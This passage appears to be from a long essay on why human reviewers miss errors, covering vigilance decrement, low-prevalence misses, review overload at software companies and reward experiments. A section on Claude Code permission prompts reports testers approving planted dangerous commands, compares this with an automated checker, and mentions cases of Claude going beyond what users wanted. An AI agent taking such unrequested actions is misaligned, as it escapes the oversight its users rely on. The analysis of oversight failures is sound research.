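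Boredom doesn't explain this well. The resting students had nothing to look at except an occasional message about the time left, which is hardly more stimulating than a letter task. But the changes in A′ are small, and Klein and Feltmate describe a later simulation showing that A′ can fall merely because a person becomes more reluctant to respond. Rest may also have increased the students' willingness to try again, not only their ability.

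Martínez-Pérez (2021) regards resource control as the model that best integrates the findings. Its weak point is that it still needs an explanation for why control declines. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, Thomson and colleagues propose that people work with less effort as they adjust to how unlikely a signal is. If so, what looks like a failing ability may be partly a choice about effort, whether conscious or not. Esterman and Rothlein found that the prospect of a reward eliminated the decline, and the opportunity-cost model explains the whole effect by what else the mind could be doing.

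### Whether watchers see less or report less

The fall in detection could come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. A stricter criterion makes people more reluctant to report signals but does not reduce their ability to detect them.

The earliest studies to separate a loss of sensitivity from a growing reluctance to report signals disagreed about which occurred, and the dispute has lasted sixty years. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a clock hand that briefly paused, found that sensitivity fell. In 1977 John Swets, who had helped develop signal detection theory, said the consistent result was a progressively stricter criterion for reporting. Where studies found a significant loss of sensitivity, it was about 20%. Two years later Raja Parasuraman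 narrowed the conditions for such a loss to tasks in which events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, as when listening for a tone slightly louder than the others.

Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from studies published between 1980 and 1992 and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority. They concluded that this loss was much more widespread than researchers had believed.

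In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected that much of this loss of sensitivity could be an illusion. People who become more cautious about reporting a signal should make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, but many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. If a watcher's hits fall from 90% to 78% over an hour while false alarms stay at zero, the watcher may only have become more cautious. Sensitivity would still appear to have dropped, because false alarms could not fall below zero.

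Researchers tested this by asking people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the tempting words, they found a shift in the criterion and no change in sensitivity.

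Fraulini (2017) disputed their theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree that they ignored large parts of the literature. But a large online and laboratory study from 2021 gives their objection some independent support, because sensitivity appeared to decline only in participants who had made hardly any false alarms from the start.

More recent work also considers lapses, moments when the person isn't attending at all. Researchers can estimate these by varying how obvious the signal is, because someone whose sensitivity has fallen will mostly miss faint signals, while someone who isn't attending will miss obvious ones too. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used this method in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When another group applied it to the data from the large 2021 study, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity.

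*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* similarly uses a model in which people are either attentive or guessing on each trial. It attributes the decline to a stricter criterion, lapses and a change in how people guess. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises resource depletion as a vague, qualitative theory. *A Structural Model of Attentional Effort Dynamics* (2025) proposes that effort varies over a watch and depends on what the watcher infers about the situation.

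If this newer picture is right, the argument for a capacity limit applies to only part of the decline. It fits lapses fairly well, since people can't decide to end a lapse they haven't noticed. It also fits the loss of sensitivity in fast, memory-heavy tasks, where sensitivity probably does fall. But people may adopt a stricter criterion simply because they have learned how rare signals are. Angus Craig argued in 1978, from 30 published studies, that people begin a session expecting too many signals and report fewer as they discover the true rate.

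### When the target is rare

If Craig's explanation is right, rarity could cause misses even when people watch only briefly. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which the target, a disk slightly larger than its neighbours, appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. As targets became more common, people had more hits and more false alarms, as they would if rarity made them more reluctant to report a target.

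Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have studied the same problem in visual search, in which a person looks through a picture for as long as they like and then says whether it contains a target. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

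This effect matters more than the vigilance decrement for anyone reviewing a system that is usually right. A break doesn't make errors more common, so even a rested reviewer can miss errors they would have caught if errors were more frequent. As the system improves and errors become rarer, the reviewer misses a larger share of them, though fewer may get through in total. At those miss rates, a reviewer would miss 160 errors in 10,000 outputs if 10% of the outputs were wrong, and 30 if 1% were.

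When targets are rare, people seem to adopt a stricter criterion and stop searching sooner. In the 2005 study, people looking for the rarest targets gave up in less time than it took, on average, to find one. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert separated the two changes in 2010 by gradually raising and lowering the frequency of targets over 1,000 trials. As targets became rarer, the criterion became stricter and people spent less time searching before saying that nothing was there. Both changes reversed as targets became more common, while sensitivity stayed about the same. They concluded that a searcher uses one threshold for deciding whether an object is a target and another for deciding when to stop looking.

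A developer reviewing code might look at the line that gives customers their discount twice, find it slightly odd, and decide it is probably fine because the last two hundred odd-looking lines were. Or they might stop reading before they reach it. Asking developers to report anything slightly odd would help only in the first case.

The stricter criterion is not necessarily a mistake. With the bell curves described earlier, the threshold that gives the lowest expected cost is

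k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)],

where p is the share of outputs that are bad, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. Take a reviewer with d′ = 2 for whom the two costs are equal. If half the output is bad, the best threshold is 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of errors. If 10% is bad, it rises to 2.1 and they catch 46%. If 1% is bad, it is 3.3, and a reviewer who is trying to make as few mistakes as possible should let through nine errors out of ten.

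That makes no sense for a baggage screener, because missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless suitcase. If 1% of output is bad and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel and the best threshold returns to 1. The reviewer again catches 84% of errors, but raises about 1,570 false alarms in every 10,000 outputs. People seem to respond more readily to rarity than to consequences they never experience. A screener sees thousands of harmless bags, but will probably never see what happens after a miss.

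Trained professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

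Radiologists with that training could therefore see the extra cancers, so lack of skill can't explain why they went unreported in the clinic. Laziness is also an odd explanation, since the radiologists did better in the session where no patient's health depended on them. But a false alarm in that session couldn't lead to a healthy woman being called back for a biopsy, and this may explain some of the improvement.

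Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected in 2007 that people looking for rare targets get into a rhythm of answering "no" and press the key before they can stop themselves. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the increase in misses for rare targets disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that the increase persisted with more difficult images, such as simulated X-rays of bags, so hasty key presses explain only part of it. An undo button would probably help a developer who immediately regrets approving a change, but it won't help one who never saw the error.

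In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues report that several attempts to get people to use a better criterion failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on each answer worked. People kept the better criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a similar result in vigilance experiments, where people who had trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals were rare. Seeded errors apply the same idea to everyday review.

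Searching for a tool in a picture is simpler than reviewing code, though, because the searcher knows what a tool looks like. A developer may be looking for a kind of error they have never seen, and after practicing on familiar errors, they might look only for those.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a large experiment on how people review an AI system's actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. In auto mode, an automated checker approves or blocks commands instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the two approaches.

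The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study in a test environment and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

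The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated checker blocked 937 (89%). Together they would have caught 943, only 6 more than the checker alone. The testers also did worse on the commands that the checker missed, where a backup was most needed. They blocked 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the checker caught (15%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, or like people learning that the prompts are nearly always harmless, but some of the difference could come from who reached the later prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

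Even if all of the difference is real, it accounts for the smaller part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen few prompts and had little time to tire, so neither depletion nor a wandering mind explains much of that. They may have learned to review less carefully in earlier work with similar tools. They may not have known enough about commands to recognise the danger, though Anthropic describes it as clear. Or they may have reasoned that a command in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, could do no harm they cared about. If so, the experiment is a poor guide to what people do with their own files.

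Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the 13.6% could reflect low sensitivity, a lax criterion or clicking almost at random.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them reflexively. If so, the reflex is specific to prompts, so general laziness explains it poorly. But plans may also deserve rejection more often. A developer can reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way, whereas a command to list files leaves little to disagree about. If only 3% of commands were objectionable, a perfect reviewer would also reject only 3%.

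The company was making a case for its own product when it published these results, since it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. It also reports that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

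An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The post acknowledges that switching to the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it does not recommend the checker as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August experiment gives no detection rate for such careful reviewers, because it tested people answering routine prompts about somebody else's code.

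## When there is more output than people can examine

A rested reviewer who knows what to look for can still miss errors because there is too much to review. They may have to divide their attention between reviewing and other tasks, have more outputs than they have time to check, or face a single output with more parts than a person can keep in mind at once. Halving the number of pull requests would help a developer who has too many to review, but not one who can't follow a single change that runs through thirty files.

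### Competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

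After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. But when people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

Laziness as a general trait doesn't explain this well. Someone too lazy to watch for malfunctions should neglect them whether or not they also have to steer an aircraft, and perhaps more when monitoring is their only task, since they would be more bored. However, an easy monitoring task could hide an effect of reliability, because when people catch nearly everything, their performance has little room to vary. People can also miss signals when they have only one task, as Mackworth's observers did while watching a clock hand.

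A shortage of capacity doesn't fully explain the result either. All participants had the same three tasks, but those whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures, so the others could presumably have caught more too. Most likely, nobody had enough attention to do all three tasks perfectly, and people who had seen the automation perform steadily spent less of their attention on checking it. Later eye-movement research supports this. Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. Other researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen, but this didn't help.

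A critic could object that dividing attention is itself a choice. Nobody forced the participants to watch their course and neglect the malfunctions, so perhaps they were capable of monitoring properly and decided not to. That may be partly true, though people often divide their attention without deciding to. But choosing which task to neglect is different from choosing not to make an effort. If participants could have caught more failures only by steering worse, they were already doing as much as they could. If they could have caught more without steering any worse, they had attention to spare, and laziness is again a possible explanation. (Whether people divide their attention in the best way is a further question, which depends on how often the automation fails and what each miss costs.)

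Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The failure of instructions is weak evidence against laziness, since a lazy person would ignore instructions too. The finding about experts is stronger evidence. Some professionals are lazy, but a lack of concern for the work would be a surprising explanation for an effect that also appears in people who have made that work their career. Psychologists have developed questionnaires to measure how prone a person is to complacency, and people's scores differ, but the questionnaires cover attitudes to automation, not willingness to work in general.

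### A company that set out to double its output

In software, competing tasks and rising volume often come together because the people who review AI-written code are also producing more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it would use AI to double its engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on how much developers could use its AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

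The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. At that point, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that got a substantive review, in which a person wrote a comment, fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up much of the difference, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The table applies the two human review rates to 100 pull requests before the increase and to the 310 that the company produced in the same amount of time afterwards.

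| | Before | After | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | × 2.1 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | × 1.1 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | × 1.9 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | × 6.0 |

Substantive reviews therefore rose by two-thirds in total, but by only about a tenth per reviewer. A direct count by He and colleagues had a similar result. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

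This pattern would follow from a fixed capacity for review. If each reviewer has time for only a certain number of careful reviews, any further pull requests will get a quick approval or no human review.

A fixed habit would produce the same pattern, however. Some developers may comment on about three pull requests a month because that feels like their fair share, however many arrive. Someone whose main job was reviewing could also manage far more than three a month, so any limit was on the time left after writing code and other work, and developers had some say in how they spent that time. To test the two explanations, the company could free some reviewers from writing code for one day a week. Reviewers who had been short of time should then write more substantive reviews, while those following a habit should not.

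The number of reviews also doesn't show how much code each one covered. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If reviewers commented on pull requests of typical size, each covered nearly twice as many lines a month in substantive reviews as before. They may have been working harder, or reading each line less closely. Developers worked slightly more overall. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11% of the total. Some of that increase is an artefact, because every extra pull request leaves another timestamp, but developers don't seem to have stopped making an effort.

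Overload also explains these results better than special trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. After the announcement, the AI-written ones also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision. In the GitHub data that Yu and colleagues analysed, by contrast, approvals rose only for AI-written changes. At the company, human review seems to have declined for all changes at once, as it would if reviewers were short of time. But the company didn't assign AI at random, and developers may have used it for different kinds of work.

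Pull requests also queued for review. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received substantive review took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell sooner because a smaller share received substantive review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in review coverage was management's decision rather than the reviewers'.

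### Why reverts can stay flat

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if less careful review had let through many more serious errors. He and colleagues also checked whether the author of an AI-written change was more likely to open a bug fix in the same place within the next week or two. These authors did open more bug fixes, but the number of new features they opened increased by about the same amount.

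These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out a smaller decline. Developers can revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault, and they may patch it instead. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number of reverts would have roughly tripled even if the share of pull requests reverted had stayed constant. According to the study's estimates, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. Without records of what each fix was for, nobody can tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

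Reverts may also miss most of what reviewers catch. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite a finding that 75% of the defects reviewers detect make code harder to develop further but don't stop it working now. If a reviewer stopped asking for clearer names and simpler structure, no customer would complain and nobody would revert anything, but in two years a developer would take longer to change the checkout page. On the other hand, if review never prevented many of the faults that lead to reverts, the company lost little protection against those faults by cutting back.

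### Review in open-source AI projects

Review coverage does not have to fall as output grows. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question developers about their understanding of the work they are responsible for. They also studied how review is changing in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with October 2025 to June 2026.

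By the spring of 2026, about 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. That is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. Yet people still reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no traces of AI use, about the same share as before.

AI-written pull requests seemed to get less review, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. In June 2026, for instance, people had reviewed 71.2% of those with detected AI use and 78.8% of the others. But these figures count every pull request equally, so projects that merge many of them have a large influence. Bodkin and colleagues also averaged the review rates of individual projects, giving more weight to projects with more active contributors. Calculated this way, the June figures were 78.1% for AI-written changes and 78.2% for the rest.

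An invented example shows how such a gap can appear and vanish. Suppose a project with 90 contributors merges 1,000 pull requests, 200 of them written by AI, and reviews 80% of both kinds. Another has 10 contributors and merges 200 pull requests, half of them written by AI, and reviews 40% of both kinds. Pooling all the pull requests gives a review rate of 67% for AI-written changes and 76% for the others. Neither project treats AI-written changes differently, but they make up a larger share of the pull requests in the project that reviews less. Weighting each project's review rates by its number of contributors gives 76% for both kinds.

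The disappearance of the gap therefore counts against the idea that reviewers generally skip a change because AI wrote it. It fits better with differences between projects. For example, small teams that produce a lot of code with AI may have nobody free to review it.

Very high volume does go with low review coverage. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 "fleet" accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, or nearly five every working day. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged work in early 2024, but only 19.8% in June 2026. However, much of the drop came from a change in which projects were active. Among projects active throughout, the June figure was 43.6%. The researchers also chose these accounts by volume alone, so some may submit routine automated updates that need little review.

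The steady 80% is also limited because it covers only merged pull requests. In early 2024, projects merged 75% of pull requests within eight weeks, but by the spring of 2026 they merged 57%. An overloaded volunteer can leave a pull request unopened without lowering the review rate of merged work. Developers at a company with a target for merged pull requests have less freedom to do that. Overload isn't the only possible reason for the drop, since the later data include many more projects and the extra submissions may have been worse.

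Reviews may have become less thorough even where coverage held up. Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell from about 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026 for pull requests without detected AI use, and to 1.4 for those with it. Much of the fall comes from longer pull requests. Among those without detected AI use, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to 600, so comments per pull request fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1, or roughly a quarter. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read. Even so, a reviewer who makes about as many comments on a long change as on a short one is probably examining each line of the long one less closely.

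### Changes too complex to keep in mind

Even with one pull request and a whole afternoon to read it, a developer may not be able to keep enough of it in mind. Working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, has a small capacity. Suppose a pull request that lets customers enter discount codes involves three files. The first adds each code the customer enters to a list, the second checks that the codes are valid, and the third subtracts a discount for every entry on the list. Each file looks correct on its own, but none of them checks for duplicates, so a customer who enters the same code twice gets the discount twice. To notice this, a reviewer has to remember how the first file builds the list while reading how the third uses it.

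Researchers call a defect delocalised if reviewers cannot find it by reading a single stretch of code. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, most of them professional developers, to review one small change and two larger ones. Participants reviewed the small change more effectively than the larger ones, and those with more working memory capacity tended to find more of the delocalised defects.

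The result for delocalised defects is what you would expect from a capacity limit. Trying harder doesn't give a person more working memory, although a determined reviewer can take notes or draw a diagram. The result for size is harder to interpret, because a large change takes more working memory to review but also gives the reviewer more time to get tired or bored and give up.

Research on the order of files has the same problem. GitHub and similar services list the files in a pull request alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which 106 participants looked for two unrelated defects in two different files. One version put the first defect's file at the top and the second defect's file at the bottom, and another version swapped them. Position made no difference to how often people found one of the defects, but the odds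 of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if 60% of people would find that defect when its file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last.

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites this experiment without mentioning that the effect applied to only one of the defects, but adds that participants spent significantly less time on the last file. A reviewer might do that because their memory was full, or because they had already found something and thought they had done enough. The experiment therefore shows that order matters for some defects, but not that working memory is the reason.

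*Breaking the Alphabet* reports a survey of 1,355 developers. Of these, 57.6% said that alphabetical order makes them switch context more and contributes to fatigue, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. Only 10.2% thought it was the best order. The respondents were experienced, most reviewed code every day, and their complaint fits what researchers know about working memory. But developers can't report bugs they never noticed, and those who dislike the current order may have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

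*Does Order Matter?* looks for the consequences in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Developers later fixed bugs involving 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and position may not be the cause, because the files are listed alphabetically rather than randomly. A folder called "docs" comes before one called "src", which usually contains the program itself, so later files may be the kind that have more bugs.

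The effect of size on attention is clearer. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%. Suppose 10% of the files in a ten-file pull request get a comment, which is one file on average. With twenty files, the odds for each would be about 60% lower, so 4.3% of them would get a comment, or slightly less than one file on average. A reviewer with a fixed capacity would behave this way, but so would one who stops after making a single useful comment.

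Overload alone doesn't explain all of the results. Rahman and colleagues found the lowest rate of later bugs in pull requests of around ten files, not in the smallest ones. They suggest that very small changes may give the reviewer too little context. Small changes may also be hurried fixes to code that already had problems. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later, perhaps because complicated files get more comments and also have more bugs.

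Eye tracking is a more direct measure of what reviewers do. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two experiments in which developers who spent longer reading through the whole code before examining individual lines found the defect sooner. The overview may have helped them recognise which lines mattered, or better reviewers may happen to read this way.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) recorded how long programmers' eyes rested on each point and how often they blinked. It treats longer fixations as a sign of strain on working memory. Blinking is harder to interpret, because people blink less during demanding reading but more during some other demanding tasks. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, which found that knowing where code had come from changed how much effort developers needed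 to check AI-written code. The load therefore depends partly on what the reviewer believes about the code.

Neither measure shows whether the reviewer understood what they saw, but an eye tracker could at least distinguish a developer who is confused by a complicated change from one who has barely looked at it.

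## Whether people withhold effort they could give

A developer who barely looks at a change may still have been able to review it well. Raising the stakes is one way to test this. If people catch more errors when more depends on the result, they must have had capacity they weren't using. Higher stakes improve performance in many experiments, so some of the decline in review seems to come from a lack of motivation rather than a limit on attention.

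The argument is sound, but it applies only to the lost performance that higher stakes restore, and only while the improvement lasts. "Motivation" is also a broad word. People may hold back because they don't care about the task, which resembles laziness, but they may also do so because something else seems more worth their attention or because they think the system has already got the answer right.

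### What else attention could be doing

Kurzban and Myers (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, explain how people might withhold effort without deciding to. The mental processes that keep a person on a goal can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task has an opportunity cost, the value of their best alternative use. On this model, the mind continually compares the costs and benefits of the current task, and people experience that comparison as a feeling of effort. When the costs begin to outweigh the benefits, the task feels harder, which prompts the person to give it less attention.

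Suppose that at nine in the morning, reviewing pull requests is worth 10 to a developer and planning a new feature is worth 4, so reviewing feels easy. By eleven they have seen thirty harmless changes. Reviewing another now seems worth only 5, and planning the feature seems worth 8. Reviewing feels like hard work, and they start thinking about the feature while still looking at the code. If a colleague then warned them that one of the next three changes would crash the online shop, reviewing would again become the best use of their attention. They should recover at once, without rest, because they haven't depleted any resource.

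According to *Inattention over time-on-task*, the value of continuing one task generally falls during a session while the value of switching to something else rises, and boredom signals the change. The study concerns media multitasking, such as using a phone during another task, which people do more the longer they work. Motivation reduces that increase. *Fatigue, boredom and objectively measured smartphone use at work* cites early experiments suggesting that an attractive alternative, such as a smartphone, may make people feel more tired and bored. If so, the same code would be more tiring to review with a phone on the desk, and the difficulty of the code would not easily explain the difference.

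In *Can tasks be inherently boring?*, Charney objects that the model reverses cause and effect. People choosing between two three-hour tasks for the same pay, watching the second hand of a clock or piloting a simulated spacecraft, would give up the same alternatives for either, yet only watching the clock would be tedious. Someone who hates chess would rather do almost anything else because chess bores them.

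A defender of the model could answer that people value piloting the spacecraft more than watching the clock, so the alternatives tempt them less. That would save the model, but the defender would also be conceding that some tasks are dull in themselves. A company should be able to improve review by giving developers an hour without messages if tempting alternatives are the problem. But if review itself is dull, developers will be just as bored during that hour.

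Daniel Cohen and Lauren Saling, whose commentary appeared alongside Charney's, ask why opportunity costs should rise so reliably with time. In the model, these costs rise because people are biased towards exploring new tasks, which protects them from investing too much in a task they overrate. Cohen and Saling object that people could just as easily overrate the alternatives. They also see no benefit in shifting attention gradually. If reviewing is still the best use of a developer's attention, the developer should keep all of it there until something else becomes better.

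This objection is stronger for laboratory tasks than for review. In an experiment where signals stay equally common, watching is as useful in the second hour as in the first, but a developer who has just read thirty clean changes has some reason to expect that reviewing the next one will be less useful.

Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, propose that people feel effort when they resist a signal, such as fatigue, boredom or frustration, that prompts them to do something else. They argue that the feeling doesn't measure cost. A child gives something up by stopping either homework or television, but only the homework feels like an effort. How a task compares with the alternatives could explain why a difficult book can stop feeling effortful once it gets good, even though watching television would be as pleasant as before. It doesn't explain why cycling up a steep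 hill to a party remains effortful however good the party promises to be.

If this criticism is right, a developer who struggles to keep reviewing has learned that they are bored or tired, but not that their attention would be more useful elsewhere. But the model could still be right that attention drifts towards whatever seems more valuable, even if the feeling of effort doesn't measure the difference in value.

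### Eighteen dollars at stake

Michael Esterman's research group tested the model in a 2014 study in which some participants could earn money by performing well on a test of sustained attention, some could finish sooner, and some got nothing extra. The rewarded participants were more accurate and responded more steadily, but accuracy declined over time at a similar rate in every group. The results suggest that people without rewards held back some effort throughout, but that the decline came from a limit that rewards couldn't remove.

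But the amount still at stake also shrank during the task. If a person can lose $18 in small steps over ten minutes, only about $9 is still at stake halfway through, and $1.80 with a minute left. Someone who weighs effort against the possible gain therefore has less and less reason to concentrate. To address this, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) designed a reward that would keep its full size until the end in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*.

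Participants watched photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. Nine in ten showed a city and one in ten a mountain, and participants had to press a key for each city but not for the mountains. In the small-loss version, they started with $18 and lost 25 cents whenever they pressed for a mountain. In the large-loss version, they lost money only if they pressed for a single mountain with a green border, and then they lost the whole $18. The experimenters said this mountain would appear at random, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

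Each group had about 18 people, who did the task twice. The table shows how much their sensitivity (d′) changed per minute over the first ten minutes.

| Group | First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | Large loss | −0.01 |
| 1b | Large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No reward | −0.11 | Large loss | 0.00 |
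| 3 | Large loss | −0.03 | Large loss | +0.02 |

The unrewarded group's d′ averaged 2.87 and fell by 0.11 a minute, so they lost roughly a third of their sensitivity in ten minutes. Small losses didn't prevent the decline, but the prospect of one large loss did in all three groups that had already practised. Of the two groups that faced the large loss in their first session, one declined as fast as the unrewarded group and the other showed no significant decline.

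These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ten minutes of attention must use up a limited resource. A change in people's willingness to press the key can't fully explain them either, because d′ accounts for both misses and false alarms. Esterman and colleagues conclude that depletion alone can't explain the decline, and that motivation alone can't either, because the large loss worked less reliably without practice. They suggest that an unfamiliar task may demand more of working memory.

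The large loss may also have given people a reason to concentrate that grew during the session. Someone who thinks a session lasts 12 minutes, and that the green-bordered mountain is equally likely to come at any point, should see an 8% chance that it will come in the first minute. If it hasn't come after ten minutes, the chance for the eleventh minute is 50%. People who had done the task before had a better idea of how long it lasted, which may be another reason the reward worked more reliably the second time. If so, the experiment shows that rising stakes can offset a decline, but not that constant stakes would.

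Esterman and colleagues acknowledge that a decline might still have appeared in a longer session. They also describe work by Hopstaken and colleagues in which participants' performance fell over two hours, as did their pupil responses, a sign of arousal. Both recovered when the experimenters then offered an incentive.

Rewards don't always work, though. Robison (2018) offered participants money or an early finish, and neither improved their performance on a sustained-attention task. The people who could leave early said they were more motivated and alert, and that their minds wandered less. They may have already been close to a limit, so that trying harder didn't help, or they may have felt more motivated without doing much differently.

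### When extra effort hides a limit

Even when payment fully restores performance, a person's capacity may still have fallen, because a tired person can make up for the loss by trying harder.

Suppose that performance is a person's capacity multiplied by the share of it they use. A fresh developer with a capacity of 100 uses 60% of it and performs at 60. After two hours, their capacity has fallen to 75, and using the same 60% gives a performance of 45. If offered a bonus, they use 80% and perform at 60 again. Their manager might conclude that they had only lacked motivation, even though they have lost a quarter of their capacity. The manager could detect the loss by offering the same bonus to a fresh developer, who would perform at 80.

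*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines the two explanations in a similar way. In this model, people move away from tasks with high opportunity costs, but the processes they use to sustain effort also weaken gradually with time on task and overload.

*Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* reports an experiment suited to testing whether people withhold effort. Participants spent 140 minutes on a test of selective attention, with rewards between minutes 20 and 40 and again between minutes 100 and 120. The early reward made no difference to performance, but the late one made people faster and more accurate, and they missed fewer responses.

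The result suggests that people withheld more effort as time went on. If fresh participants had been holding back as much as tired ones, the early reward should have helped too, unless they were already doing about as well as the task allowed. But money didn't reverse every effect of fatigue. Brain recordings showed that the P300, an electrical response to a stimulus, had become smaller and later, and a reward restored its size but not its timing.

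The late reward also lasted only twenty minutes, so the experiment can't show that anyone could have kept up the extra effort for two hours. A company might reasonably pay a tired developer a bonus to review one urgent change, but assuming the same bonus would work for forty pull requests every week would be risky.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

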